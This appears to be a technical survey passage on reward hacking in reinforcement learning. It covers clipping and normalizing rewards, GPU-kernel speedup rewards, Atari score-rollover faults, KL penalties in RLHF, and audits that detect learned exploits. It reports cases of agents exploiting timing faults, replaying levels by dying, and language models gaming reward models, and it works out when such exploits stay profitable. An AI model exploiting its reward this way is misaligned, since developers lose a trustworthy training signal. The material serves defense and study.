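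Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, also subtract a mean without dividing, and they cap the speedup at 3 to limit the effect of rare timing errors. A correct program earns 1 plus its capped speedup, or at most 4 per turn. They subtract the mean reward of the other answers in the group, rather than of the whole group, so that a rare success doesn't raise its own baseline. In the eight-answer example, the exploit gets +2.86, correct programs get +0.57 and wrong programs get −1.71.

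Liu and colleagues set the cap at 3 because larger speedups are uncommon for current models, though genuine ones exist, such as the 64-fold improvement. They rely on a separate check, not the cap, to stop exploits. It marks an answer as incorrect if none of the GPU code the model was asked to write runs.

### Milestones, logarithms and raw ratios

*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the speedup ratio with four fixed reward levels. A program earns −1 if it is incorrect and 1 if it is correct. A correct program earns 2 if it is also more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 if it beats both ordinary PyTorch and PyTorch's optimizing compiler, `torch.compile`, by that margin. A faulty reading of 10 ns therefore earns 3, the same as a program that really beats both by that margin.

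They compared this reward with the raw ratio of the compiler's time to the program's time, again with −1 for incorrect programs. The results are for all 250 KernelBench tasks:

| Result | Milestones | Raw ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| Faster than ordinary PyTorch | 98.4% | 90.4% |
| Faster than `torch.compile` | 96.8% | 60.4% |
| Average speedup over ordinary PyTorch | 2.60 | 1.70 |
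| Average speedup over `torch.compile` | 2.11 | 1.25 |

Training with the milestone reward clearly made the model's programs faster, with little change in correctness. But besides having an upper limit, this reward differs from the raw ratio in that it leaves out small differences in speed and adds a comparison with ordinary PyTorch.

Dai and colleagues also trained with PPO and a value network, not with group normalization. They object to the raw ratio partly because it favors tasks where large speedups are easy. Group normalization already puts the rewards for each task on a common scale, so part of the improvement might not carry over to GRPO.

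CUDAPERF, the trainer from *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (July 2026), does use GRPO, with groups of 16. For a correct program with speedup S over a sequential version, its speed reward is

clip(log₂ S, −0.5, 4).

The reward reaches its upper limit of 4 at a 16-fold speedup, so a spike of 1,000,000 gets 4 instead of about 20. A program that fails all its tests gets −2. In the eight-answer example, the advantages are then +2.29 for the exploit, +0.13 for correct programs and −0.94 for wrong ones. A raw reward of 0 or 1 with a cap of 3 would give the same advantages, because group normalization depends only on the relative spacing of the rewards.

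The clip doesn't bound CUDAPERF's total reward, because the trainer also adds a score from a small neural network that rates the structure of the code. The network's last layer is linear, so its score has no fixed limit. An unusual program could cause a spike in that score even if its measured speed is normal.

The paper tests its reward by removing whole parts of it, never only the clip or only the logarithm. Removing the structural score lowers correctness on KernelBench from 93% to 84% and the average speedup from 6.41× to 4.3×.

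Guo, Lin and Yang (2026), in *DRTriton*, came closer to isolating the effect of the logarithm. They kept the rest of the training fixed and compared the logarithm of the speedup with the raw speedup and several smaller powers of it. The logarithm gave the highest share of correct programs and the highest share that ran faster than the reference.

DRPO separates correct answers from wrong ones before it considers speed. It divides a total weight of 1 among the correct answers in proportion to exp(speed reward/0.1), and a separate term lowers the probability of the wrong ones. If the speed reward is the speedup itself, a correct program with a speedup of 2 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with a speedup of 1. Using the natural logarithm of the speedup reduces this to 1,024 times, so more of the correct programs influence training.

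A spike of 1,000,000 would receive almost all the weight under either formula. The honest correct programs would contribute almost nothing, but this part of the update would not make them less likely, and the wrong programs would still be discouraged. The separation therefore prevents the worst effect in the eight-answer example, even though the logarithm has no upper limit.

### Which results isolate the bound

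None of these studies compares two GRPO runs that differ only in a cap on the speed reward. The bound of √(G − 1) is a mathematical result, but the training benefit of clipping before normalization remains unmeasured.

| Source | What the reported comparison changes | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Only the division by σ | That the division can cause collapse, on household tasks |
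| Guo and colleagues | Only the formula for the speed reward | The benefit of compression under DRPO, without a cap |
| Dai and colleagues | Milestones or the raw ratio | The benefit of the whole milestone scheme under PPO |
| CUDAPERF | Whole components of the reward | The value of the structural and execution-based parts |
| *AMDKernelVault* | The division, without scores for both versions | That removing it coincided with stable training |
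| *CUDA-L1* | Training stages and the choice of example programs | Nothing about reward smoothing on its own |
| Baronio and colleagues | Training over one turn or several, and how to combine their scores | Nothing about normalization on its own |

A direct test would be to train the same model on the same tasks with a known rate of faulty readings, once with rewards capped before group normalization and once without the cap. It would need one condition where the faults are random and another where the model can cause them.

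## Which exploits stay profitable after the spike is capped

A cap limits how much an exploit earns each time it pays, but has no effect on how often it pays. Suppose honest behavior earns b per step on average, the cap is c, and an exploit earns c once every k steps and nothing in between. The exploit is still the better strategy whenever

c/k > b.

With b = 0.1 and c = 1, capping removes the incentive only if k exceeds 10. Without the cap, a reward of 1,000,000 would keep the exploit profitable up to k = 10,000,000. The cap therefore stops only the slower exploits. The same rule applies to unreliable exploits, with 1/k as the chance of success. For the speed reward, where the best honest program earns 1.25, any exploit that works more than 62.5% of the time stays profitable under a cap of 2.

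Here b is what the agent can earn at its current skill. A low-skill agent that earns 0.01 per step gains from exploits with k up to 100. Once it has found one, the reward gives it little incentive to improve at the task.

The condition also assumes that the agent gives up all honest reward between payments. If it still earns e per step while it works on the exploit, the exploit wins whenever

c > b + (k − 1)·(b − e).

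With e = 0.08, the limit rises from 10 to 46. If the agent loses no honest reward by using the exploit, so that e = b, the exploit is profitable at any k as long as c is above b.

Lowering the cap further has limited benefit because the cap also applies to honest rewards. If honest behavior earns a reward of 1 every ten steps, lowering the cap from 1 to 0.5 halves both the honest reward and the exploit's capped reward, so the exploit is still more profitable if it is rewarded more often than once every ten steps. In such a task, a cap can make an exploit unprofitable only if the exploit is rewarded less often than honest behavior. An exploit rewarded at every step earns the full cap, c, per step, which is the most any strategy can earn.

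### Discounting, one-time exploits and early endings

With a discount factor γ, honest behavior is worth b/(1 − γ). If the exploit's first payment comes at the kth step, the exploit is worth c·γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γᵏ), so it wins when

c·γᵏ⁻¹ > b·(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

| Break-even interval k, with b = 0.1 | Uncapped reward of 1,000,000 | Cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| γ = 0.99 | about 1,146 | 9.6 |

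Even without a cap, discounting makes most slow exploits unprofitable. It barely affects the exploits that survive capping, which yield reward every few steps.

The same inequality covers an exploit that works only once, because the left side is the value of a single exploit reward after k steps and the right side is the honest reward lost during those steps. A one-time exploit is therefore worth attempting under the same condition as a repeatable one, but it does less harm. With b = 0.1 and a cap of 1, the agent gives up at most ten steps of honest work for it, or 1% of a 1,000-step episode. For an uncapped reward of 1,000,000, it would give up the whole episode.

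If the exploit ends the episode, the agent also loses all later honest reward. With an honest reward of b = 0.1 per step and no discounting, a capped reward of 1 is worth taking only in the last ten steps. In a task without a time limit, the capped reward has to exceed b/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.5 at γ = 0.8. A reward of 1 is therefore enough to make the more short-sighted agent end the episode, but not the more patient one.

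### Transformations that preserve the ranking of policies

A reward change's effect on returns determines whether it removes an incentive. In the table, G is the original return, T is the length of the episode, s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, and s₀ is the first situation.

| New reward | New return | Is the ranking of policies unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| a·r, with a > 0 | a·G | Always |
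| r + m | G + m·(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) | Only if T does not depend on the policy |
| r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | G − Φ(s₀) | Always, if Φ is 0 when the episode ends |
| clip(r), tanh r, log(1 + r), sign of r | No fixed relation to G | Not in general |

The third row is potential shaping, which adds to each reward the change in Φ, a score of the situation. When these changes are summed, every score cancels except that of the first situation, which the policy cannot influence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that positive scaling and a form of potential shaping both turn the return into a constant times G plus another constant.

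*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that adding a term F to the reward preserves the ranking of policies under every possible reward function if and only if F alone gives every policy the same return. Subtracting a mean reward is therefore safe only if the agent cannot change the length of its episodes.

For discounted tasks that never end, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats adding a constant to the reward as a special case of potential shaping. Setting the potential Φ to −m/(1 − γ) everywhere adds exactly m at each step. If episodes do end, Φ has to be zero at the end, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes, so the last step adds m/(1 − γ), the discounted value of receiving m forever. Designers can therefore shift rewards safely when episode lengths vary by adding this larger amount at the last step and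 m at every other step.

If an exploit has a higher raw return than honest behavior, it will still rank higher after any transformation that preserves the ranking of strategies. Removing the exploit's advantage therefore requires changing that ranking, which can also change the order of honest strategies, as clipping sometimes does.

Normalizing rewards with a fixed divisor does not by itself reduce the incentive to exploit, because it multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. If an exploit earns 1,000,000 every 1,000 steps and honest behavior earns 0.1 per step, the exploit earns 10,000 times as much both before and after the division.

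### When the scale changes during training

The rule has exceptions because a running divisor changes over time. If the agent in this example has used its exploit for most of training, the standard deviation of VecNormalize's running return is about 200,000.

Agents that store rewards after normalizing them are an exception. An honest reward of 0.1 per step stored when the divisor was 1 is still 0.1, while each reward from the exploit is now stored as about 5, or 0.005 per step. The old honest data therefore look 20 times better than the exploit. This effect ends when the agent collects fresh honest data, which are now normalized to 0.0000005 per step. Storing raw rewards and normalizing them when they are read avoids the mismatch.

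Another exception is an objective with a term that the code does not divide, such as a bonus for random behavior or a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy. Dividing the rewards by 200,000 then has the same effect as multiplying that term's weight by 200,000. This can suppress the exploit, but it also suppresses learning of the intended task. A growing divisor can also make an agent lose the skills it needs to reach the exploit, as in Dann and Thangarajah's games.

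VecNormalize's own clip at ±10 doesn't remove the incentive here, because the exploit's payments of 5 pass through it unchanged.

### A fault worth nearly a million points in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play it and seven other games with an evolution strategy, a method that needs no gradients from the reward. One network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. Instead of advancing to the second level, the game made the platforms blink and the score climbed to nearly a million, for reasons the researchers could not explain. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the previous record was around 24,000, and the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

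The method limits the influence of extreme scores more strictly than any clip on the score would. In each round, it creates 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, lets each play one episode, and ranks them by score. The next network combines the changes in the best 50, weighting the copy in place i in proportion to ln 50.5 − ln i. The best copy always gets 8.2% of the weight and the fiftieth 0.02%, so the top copy has the same influence on the update whether it leads by one point or by a million.

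This protected the update from the spike, but the incentive to use the exploit remained because the exploit still ranked first. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also did not clip the game's rewards.

Clipping the rewards might not have helped much, because the points came steadily rather than in one spike. Episodes lasted at most 25,000 decisions, so a million points is an average of about 40 per decision. A cap would have reduced the size of each reward without making rewards less frequent.

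Capping each episode's total score could have worked better. The network triggered the fault in only 8 of 30 test episodes. With a cap at the old record of 24,000, those eight would add 6,400 to the average, well below the next-best training run's average of 16,673. The other 22 episodes would have to average about 14,000 to make up the difference, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe the scores in those episodes as low. Such a cap would still reward the agent for triggering the fault in more episodes.

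The on-screen counter rolls over after 99,999, and it did so many times during the exploit. If the training code had subtracted each reading from the next, the rewards would have added up to no more than 99,999, because every rollover would have produced a loss of nearly 100,000. Clipping to [−1, 1] would have reduced each of those losses to 1 and made the exploit look better than in the raw rewards.

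In another Q*bert run, the agent repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the platform and collected the points for killing the enemy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the points earned back the life the agent lost, while according to the later account, the game failed to count the lost life. Either way, clipping the agent's rewards would not stop the agent from repeating this, because clipping doesn't change the game's own score or count of lives.

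Loops like this one can consist entirely of ordinary rewards. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents that die on purpose in the game Road Runner because dying at the right moment lets them replay part of the first level, where they score more than on the second. A cap that doesn't change ordinary rewards won't prevent this exploit. Clipping to [−1, 1] even biases agents toward such loops of small rewards, as *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) also describes.

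A hard constraint, which blocks a behavior, can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty can, according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). But the constraint has to recognize the exploit. In Road Runner, a trained network meant to block fatal moves could miss deaths that looked unlike its training examples, and the agent could learn a new version of the exploit from them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that, to the agent, a bug is just part of how the environment works. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning as exceptionally prone to breaking the constraints that developers impose.

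### Heavy-tailed errors and the penalty for drifting

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. Trainers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer x and P(x) the trained model's. The hope is that a model that stays close to its starting point can't exploit errors in the reward very much.

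*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that limiting KL divergence does not limit the average reward if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For any target M and any limit ε, however small, some distribution of answers has an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

The proof raises the total probability of rewards above a threshold t to a/t, for some constant a. Since each is at least t, the average reward rises by at least about a. The KL divergence is at most about (a/t)·ln(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. With heavy tails, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases.

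Suppose a numerical fault gives a reward of 1,000,000 and the starting model triggers it once in 10¹² answers. Raising that rate to once in 100,000 adds 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.00015, so a penalty on the divergence hardly increases.

A second theorem extends the result to language models that write one token at a time. So if errors make the reward heavy-tailed while the true usefulness of answers is light-tailed, the average reward can grow without limit while the model ends up no more useful than it was at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

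A bounded reward is light-tailed, so the possible gain provably goes to zero along with the KL divergence. For a reward between 0 and c, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in average reward to c·√(KL/2). With a cap of 10 and a divergence of 0.00015, that limit is about 0.09, while the fault itself would add only 0.0001.

The cap makes the exploit expensive but doesn't rule it out. To earn 10 from nearly every answer, the model has to trigger the fault nearly every time, which takes a KL divergence of ln(10¹²), or 27.6. With a penalty weight β, an honest average of b and an original probability q of the exploit, exploiting all the time still beats the starting model when

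c − b > β·ln(1/q).

For b = 1, this holds for any β below 0.33. The condition depends on the exploit's probability only through its logarithm, so even an extremely rare exploit can stay profitable when the penalty is weak.

The bound also has to apply to each reward separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the average reward doesn't prevent the problem. The model can still reach the ceiling through a few enormous rewards, and training otherwise favors staying close to the starting model.

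Their theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They also tested two open reward models and found that rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. The highest reward they found in a search for adversarial inputs to one of the models was only 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. Using that input in 1% of answers would raise the average by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.

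A speed reward is more likely to produce heavy tails. If faulty timings are spread evenly down to zero, the probability that reference time divided by measured time exceeds x falls only in proportion to 1/x.

Even when errors are light-tailed, the guarantee that optimization improves true usefulness assumes that they are independent of it, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. They also warn that a bound can misrepresent the task. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses, although real financial returns are heavy-tailed.

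### Bounded rewards against reward hacking in RLHF

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether bounding the reward helps. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO on a learned reward. Without any mitigation, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. Some answers were long and evasive, and others were strings of impressive-sounding words. Capping the reward at 5 reduced the problem, and so did a larger KL penalty.

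The study then compared several treatments. Another language model judged the trained model's answers against its answers from before reinforcement learning, with a correction for length, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

| Treatment of the score r | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.00% |
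| Rescale to 0–1 by the running minimum and maximum | 66.98% |
| PAR | 70.81% |

As the ranking argument predicts, normalization did not stop the hacking. More surprisingly, the clip also failed, because its limits move with the running mean. When the model learns to earn higher scores, the mean and the ceiling both rise, so there is always more to gain.

Rescaling by the minimum and maximum is also a linear change, so the most likely reason it worked is that it shrinks the reward but not the KL penalty. If scores range over 20 units, dividing them by 20 has the same effect as raising the penalty's weight from the 0.005 used to 0.1, a value that also reduced hacking in a separate test. The method's win rate declined in a second pass through the data, which suggests that the rescaling had only slowed the hacking.

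Fu and colleagues propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which subtracts a reference answer's score from the raw reward r and applies the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to the difference, giving a value between 0 and 1. Raising an answer's score from 5 to 10 above the reference adds 5 to the raw reward but only 0.0066 to PAR's. At a penalty weight of 0.005, the raw gain would offset the penalty for a KL divergence of 1,000, while the PAR gain would offset the penalty for only 1.3.

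The sigmoid never becomes completely flat, so a small incentive to raise the reward further remains. Fu and colleagues therefore describe PAR as delaying hacking. They also found that the reward model's preferences stopped tracking the judged quality of answers above a level of about 0.8, so PAR flattens the reward roughly where it is least reliable.

The benefit of bounding the reward depends on the algorithm and the model. With PPO, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model without PAR fell to a win rate of zero, while the one with PAR remained stable. With GRPO, which has no value network, a Llama model fell from 68% to 52% without PAR and still ended at 62% with it. On Qwen3-4B with GRPO, the model without PAR did slightly better than the one with it, at 84% against 81%. This pattern supports the paper's explanation that bounding helps largely by keeping the value network stable. The study is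 good evidence that a fixed bound reduces exploitation of a flawed reward model, but its raw scores contained no numerical spikes.

### Experiments with faulty sensors

The closest experiments on faulty measurements come from Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They added faults to three simulated control tasks and also used four small grid games with built-in loopholes. None of their baselines is a cap, but the survival condition gives a rough idea of what one would do:

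- **Reacher**, a robot arm, gets a one-time bonus of 50 for keeping its tip in a small region for 15 steps. The ordinary reward is minus the distance to a target, minus a cost for effort. With rewards clipped to [−1, 1], holding the tip there would pay only if the region were within about 0.07 units of the target. Without the clip, it would pay at distances up to about 3.3.
- **HalfCheetah**, a running robot, gets a bonus of at least 230 at every step in which it runs fast with its front end close to the ground. If it can hold that posture while running, the exploit has k = 1 and survives any cap.
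- **Rocks and Diamonds**, a grid game, pays 1 per step for a diamond and −1 for a rock. Flipping a switch changes the reward for a rock to 10. A cap of 1 per object would still make a rock worth as much as a diamond, when it should count as a loss.

The ordinary learner still exploited the loopholes in the grid games when rewards were scaled to between −1 and 1. This is expected, because scaling by a constant preserves the ranking of behaviors by reward.

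Their own method judges a reward by the behavior it would lead to. When a reward differs noticeably from what a learned model predicts, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it does at least as well by the agent's current estimates. In all seven tasks, the result was comparable to training on the true reward, though training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the control tasks. The method also needs some initial data without exploits. In the grid game where the team tried it without such data, it did no better than the ordinary learner.

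Two simpler defenses work more like a cap. The first discards every experience with a surprising reward. In the same grid game, this also discarded useful information, and the agent never reached the best policy. The second trains the agent on the predictions of a reward model that is frozen after learning from the clean data. This matched the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In one of the other two, a game in which a supervisor is sometimes absent, the frozen model predicted the reward incorrectly and true performance collapsed.

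## Checking whether a defense is hiding a fault

In several Atari games, an agent that reaches 1,000,000 points receives a reward of about −1,000,000. The score counter rolls over to zero, and the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the software that connects learning agents to the games, computes each reward as the change in score. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, reports the fault in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender. In their tests of Rainbow, an extension of DQN, Asterix scores rose to 1,000,000 and then fell to random values below that, as if training had failed. The agent was actually playing almost perfectly and passing a million points many times in a single game.

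Reward clipping kept the fault from disturbing training. *Rainbow* (2017) lists a clip to [−1, 1] among its settings, so a rollover gave the agent a reward of −1, and the next points it scored offset it. Toromanoff and colleagues recognized the same erratic Asterix scores in the published results of Ape-X, an agent that collects experience on hundreds of processors at once. Ape-X very probably clipped its rewards too. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018), which introduced Ape-X, extends the method of *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), whose agent clipped rewards to [−1, 1].

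Researchers compare agents by their raw scores, which the clip doesn't protect. An agent that earned 2,300,000 points appears in the results with 300,000, below an agent that died at 900,000. If an agent's real scores are spread evenly over several million points, its reported average is about 500,000 however well it plays. Without the clip, the fault would also have harmed training. An agent with 999,900 points would lose a million by scoring again, so its best strategy would be to end the game.

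Toromanoff and colleagues recommend tracking very negative rewards. None of the 61 games they tested has a genuine reward below −1,000, so they treat anything lower as a probable rollover and ignore it. This also drops the few points that caused the rollover, but that loss hardly matters.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, repaired the environment instead. They were training agents on Montezuma's Revenge with Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores promising game states and returns to them before exploring further. Its final training phase multiplies rewards by a constant without clipping them, so a score rollover would have caused an enormous penalty. After the repair, agents that used some built-in knowledge of the game averaged 1,731,645 points, more than the human record of 1.2 million. With the time limit removed, one agent often exceeded 40 million.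 The unrepaired software would have reported less than a million for each of these games.

Results for other games suggest that the fault is more widespread. Go-Explore's search phase looks for the highest raw score, and in 8 of 55 games its average best score was between 996,220 and 999,999. In Video Pinball it was 999,999, although Sullivan and colleagues give the maximum as 89 million. A search would stop at such values if playing on made the score drop by a million points. The same fault can therefore make scores erratic for an agent that learns from clipped rewards and limit the scores that a search for the highest raw score can reach.

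### Four steps of an audit

Toromanoff and colleagues found another ALE fault by chance. It leaves the game Battle Zone running forever without any reward. A routine audit is a more dependable way to find such faults.

1. **Log raw rewards before every transformation.** The logging code belongs directly around the reward program, beneath the finite check, the clip and the normalizer. An average can hide rare extremes, so the log should also hold the lowest and highest values and a count for each power of ten. Episode totals deserve their own entry because a total can be impossible even when every single reward looks normal. Toromanoff and colleagues consider the highest published score in the game Atlantis, 2,311,815, almost certainly wrong because an agent could hardly earn that much in the 30 minutes allowed.

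2. **Record the clip rate by sign, reward term and training stage.** A rising rate at the upper limit is the more urgent warning because it may mean that the agent is learning an exploit. Separate terms matter because two faults can cancel: a speed term of 1,000,000 and a size penalty of −1,000,000 add up to an ordinary 0. If training uses several machines, a separate rate for each can expose a single bad clock.

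3. **Save the inputs behind each extreme value.** For the speed reward, these are both raw clock readings, the program, the machine, the software versions and the random seed. For a simulator, they include the full physical state before the step. A small random sample of ordinary rewards belongs in the same store, because an overflow that lands inside the legal range never triggers the clip.

4. **Replay them.** Recomputing the reward from the saved readings tests the formula. If exact arithmetic gives a different result, the reward code is at fault. Running the saved program again tests the measurement. An extreme value that disappears was probably a one-off error. One that returns may be honest or an exploit, and *CUDA-L1*'s repeat measurement on a second GPU can't tell these apart. That takes a different kind of evidence, such as an independent timer or a check that the program did the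 work.

### Telling an accident from a learned exploit

As the agent changes during training, the clip rate stays about the same if the agent has no influence on the fault, and rises if it has learned to trigger the fault. The numbers in this table are invented. Rewards unaffected by the fault average 1.1, the cap is 5, and each stage covers 250,000 answers.

| Stage | Accident: clipped answers | Accident: average clipped reward | Exploit: clipped answers | Exploit: average clipped reward |
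|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 (0.01%) | 1.10 | 25 (0.01%) | 1.10 |
| 2 | 23 (0.01%) | 1.10 | 100 (0.04%) | 1.10 |
| 3 | 27 (0.01%) | 1.10 | 3,000 (1.2%) | 1.15 |
| 4 | 24 (0.01%) | 1.10 | 77,500 (31%) | 2.31 |

In the second stage, the exploit's clip rate has quadrupled, while the average reward is unchanged to two decimal places. The clip rate therefore gives the earlier warning, as long as there are enough clipped answers to count. An increase from 12 clipped answers to 24 is about the smallest doubling that stands out from chance by two standard deviations. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 answers, collecting the first 12 cases takes 1.2 million answers.

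The rate can rise even if the agent hasn't learned an exploit. Legitimate rewards may have reached the limit, or real progress may make the fault more likely, as with the 64-tick clock, which reads zero more often for faster programs. Atari rollovers begin only when an agent plays well enough to reach a million points, and the agent gains nothing from them. A new driver or machine can also raise the rate partway through a run.

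A flat clipping rate does not rule out an exploit. The policy may have learned the exploit before logging began, or the exploit may produce rewards slightly below the limit. If the limit depends on running statistics, the exploit's rewards can also widen it, so fewer of them are clipped.

Rerunning saved policies resolves most of these cases. The engineer runs a checkpoint from each stage on the same tasks and the same machine. If the later policies still trigger the fault more often, the hardware did not cause the increase. The engineer then runs legitimate hand-written programs that are as fast as the agent's. If these trigger the fault as often as the agent's programs do, the increase comes from speed. If they rarely trigger it, something else in the agent's programs is triggering it.

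### A direct measurement of clip exploitation

In October 2026, *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* measured whether the model had learned to exploit the loophole in the paper's clipped progress reward. The experiment involved no numerical fault, but the same method would work for one.

A language model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted household tasks in a text simulation. A second language model read each failed attempt and marked the steps at which the agent achieved, broke or repaired a subgoal. From these labels, a program computed a progress score Φ between 0 and 1, and each step earned the change in Φ, clipped to ±0.3. Without the clip, the changes would add up to the final score, Φ_T. The amount by which the clip overpays an attempt is therefore

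E = Σ clip(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}, −0.3, 0.3) − Φ_T.

For example, if an agent breaks, repairs and again achieves the first of three linked subgoals, the paper's formula changes Φ by −0.83, +0.50 and +0.33. Clipping gives the agent 0.3 too much reward for this detour.

Because the team had saved the labels, it could compute E for every attempt in three training runs of 150 steps with 128 attempts each:

| Measure | Range across the three runs |
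|---|---|
| Attempts in which the agent broke and repaired a subgoal | 1.2–1.5% |
| Attempts overpaid by more than 0.05 | 0.8–1.0% |
| Attempts underpaid by more than 0.05 | 2.9–3.3% |
| Average of E | −0.004 to −0.003 |
| Overpayment as a share of all positive reward | 1.1–1.4% |

The trend matters more than these averages, because a profitable exploit would probably have kept spreading. In the first 25 training steps, 0.6–0.7% of attempts contained a break and a repair. The share peaked at 1.6–2.3% in the middle of training and ended at 1.0–1.6%. The overpayment stayed between 0.5% and 2.1% of positive reward in every block of 25 steps. This is fairly good evidence that the agents did not learn such an exploit.

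The first trend is less reassuring than it looks, because the team labeled only failures and counted successful attempts as having no cycles. The paper reports that as the agent improved in household training with this model, the number of failures fell from about 116 per batch of 128 to 14. If the three runs followed the same course, the share of failures with a cycle rose from under 1% to roughly 10%. That rise may only mean that the remaining failures were on harder tasks, with more mistakes to repair. The steady excess reward is better evidence, because it measures the reward the agent actually received after clipping.

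The labels are also unreliable for the events that make up a cycle. When the same model labeled 1,000 failed attempts twice, only 54–65% of the repairs it marked in one pass appeared in the other. And the measurement covers only household tasks, but the clip distorts rewards most in the online shopping tasks.

### Repairing and testing the reward

A repair belongs where the wrong number first appears. For a score counter that rolls over at M, the following formula gives the correct change:

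d = ((new − old + M/2) mod M) − M/2.

Suppose an Atari score rises by 500, from 999,800 to 1,000,300, and the counter wraps around to 300. The plain difference is −999,500. Adding 500,000 gives −499,500, which is 500,500 modulo 1,000,000, and subtracting 500,000 leaves the correct 500. The formula works as long as the true change is smaller than M/2, here 500,000, in either direction.

Fixing the 16-bit timer requires a wider counter. The timer reads 8.464 ms for a 74 ms program, and no formula can correct that reading, because a program that really took 8.464 ms would produce the same one.

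Sometimes a workaround is quicker than a repair. A second fault in ALE's version of Montezuma's Revenge prevents an agent on its last life from advancing to the next level. For one version of Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues avoided this by ending each episode at the first death. That kept the fault out of their results without making the game easier, but left it in the software for the next user.

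Boundary-value tests check the inputs on either side of each limit. For a speed reward with a reference time of 10 ms, a minimum of 2 ms and a timeout of 100 ms, they include:

| Measured time | Required result |
|---|---|
| −1 ms, 0, NaN or infinity | Rejected |
| 1.999 ms | Rejected |
| 2 ms | 5 |
| 100 ms | 0.1 |
| 100.001 ms | Rejected |
| A real delay of 74 ms | About 0.135 |

The last row tests the timer together with the formula. With the 16-bit counter, it returns 1.18 and fails.

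Randomized tests are used to look for cases that nobody thought of, and their results depend on how the inputs are chosen. If a test draws times evenly between 0 and 100 ms, only about one in 10,000 is below 0.01 ms. If it draws the logarithm of the time evenly between 10 ns and 100 ms, about 43% are.

The right answer for a random input is often unknown, so the test checks general properties. Every accepted reward must be finite and within its range, and a longer real delay must never receive a higher reward than a shorter one. Progress rewards must sum to zero over a detour that returns to its starting point. Random sequences of breaks and repairs would expose the clip's loophole in the household tasks, which single-step tests can't reveal. Every extreme input saved during the audit should also become a permanent test.

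### Removing what the fault left behind

Fixing the code leaves faulty rewards in the agent's memory. Ape-X's memory holds about two million steps and discards the oldest first, so the agent may train on a faulty reward repeatedly until about two million newer steps have arrived. If the memory contains the raw inputs, the engineer can recompute the rewards. If it contains only clipped rewards, the engineer can't tell a faulty 5 from a correct one, so it is safest to delete both. The engineer also has to recompute stored priorities and reward sums over several steps, and restore contaminated normalizer statistics from a clean checkpoint.

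If the spike was an accident and the clip limited its effect, training can usually continue from the current policy. After an exploit, it is safer to return to a checkpoint from before the clip rate began to rise. Continuing with the repaired reward may work poorly under group normalization. Suppose the policy uses the exploit in 99% of its answers, and those answers now get a reward of 0. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one answer without the exploit is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. The policy learns nothing from the other 92% of groups, because all the rewards in each group are equal.

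Published results also need correcting. Researchers who logged raw rewards can add a million points for each Atari rollover. Otherwise they have to run the agents again, because they can't tell from an average score how many rollovers occurred.

### When the fault is gone

Five results together justify calling a fault removed:

- **The saved cases pass.** Every extreme input from the audit now produces the correct reward or a rejection.

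- **Enough random tests pass.** If a fault appears with probability p per test, n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about n = 3/p. Ruling out a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tests therefore takes 300,000 tests without a failure, on inputs that resemble those in training.

- **The old exploit no longer pays.** The policy that had learned the exploit should earn no more from it than from honest work, even after further training with the repaired reward. Starting from this policy is a harder test than starting afresh, because the agent doesn't have to rediscover the behavior.

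- **Values beyond the old breaking point look right.** In Montezuma's Revenge, scores continued past 1,000,000 after the repair.

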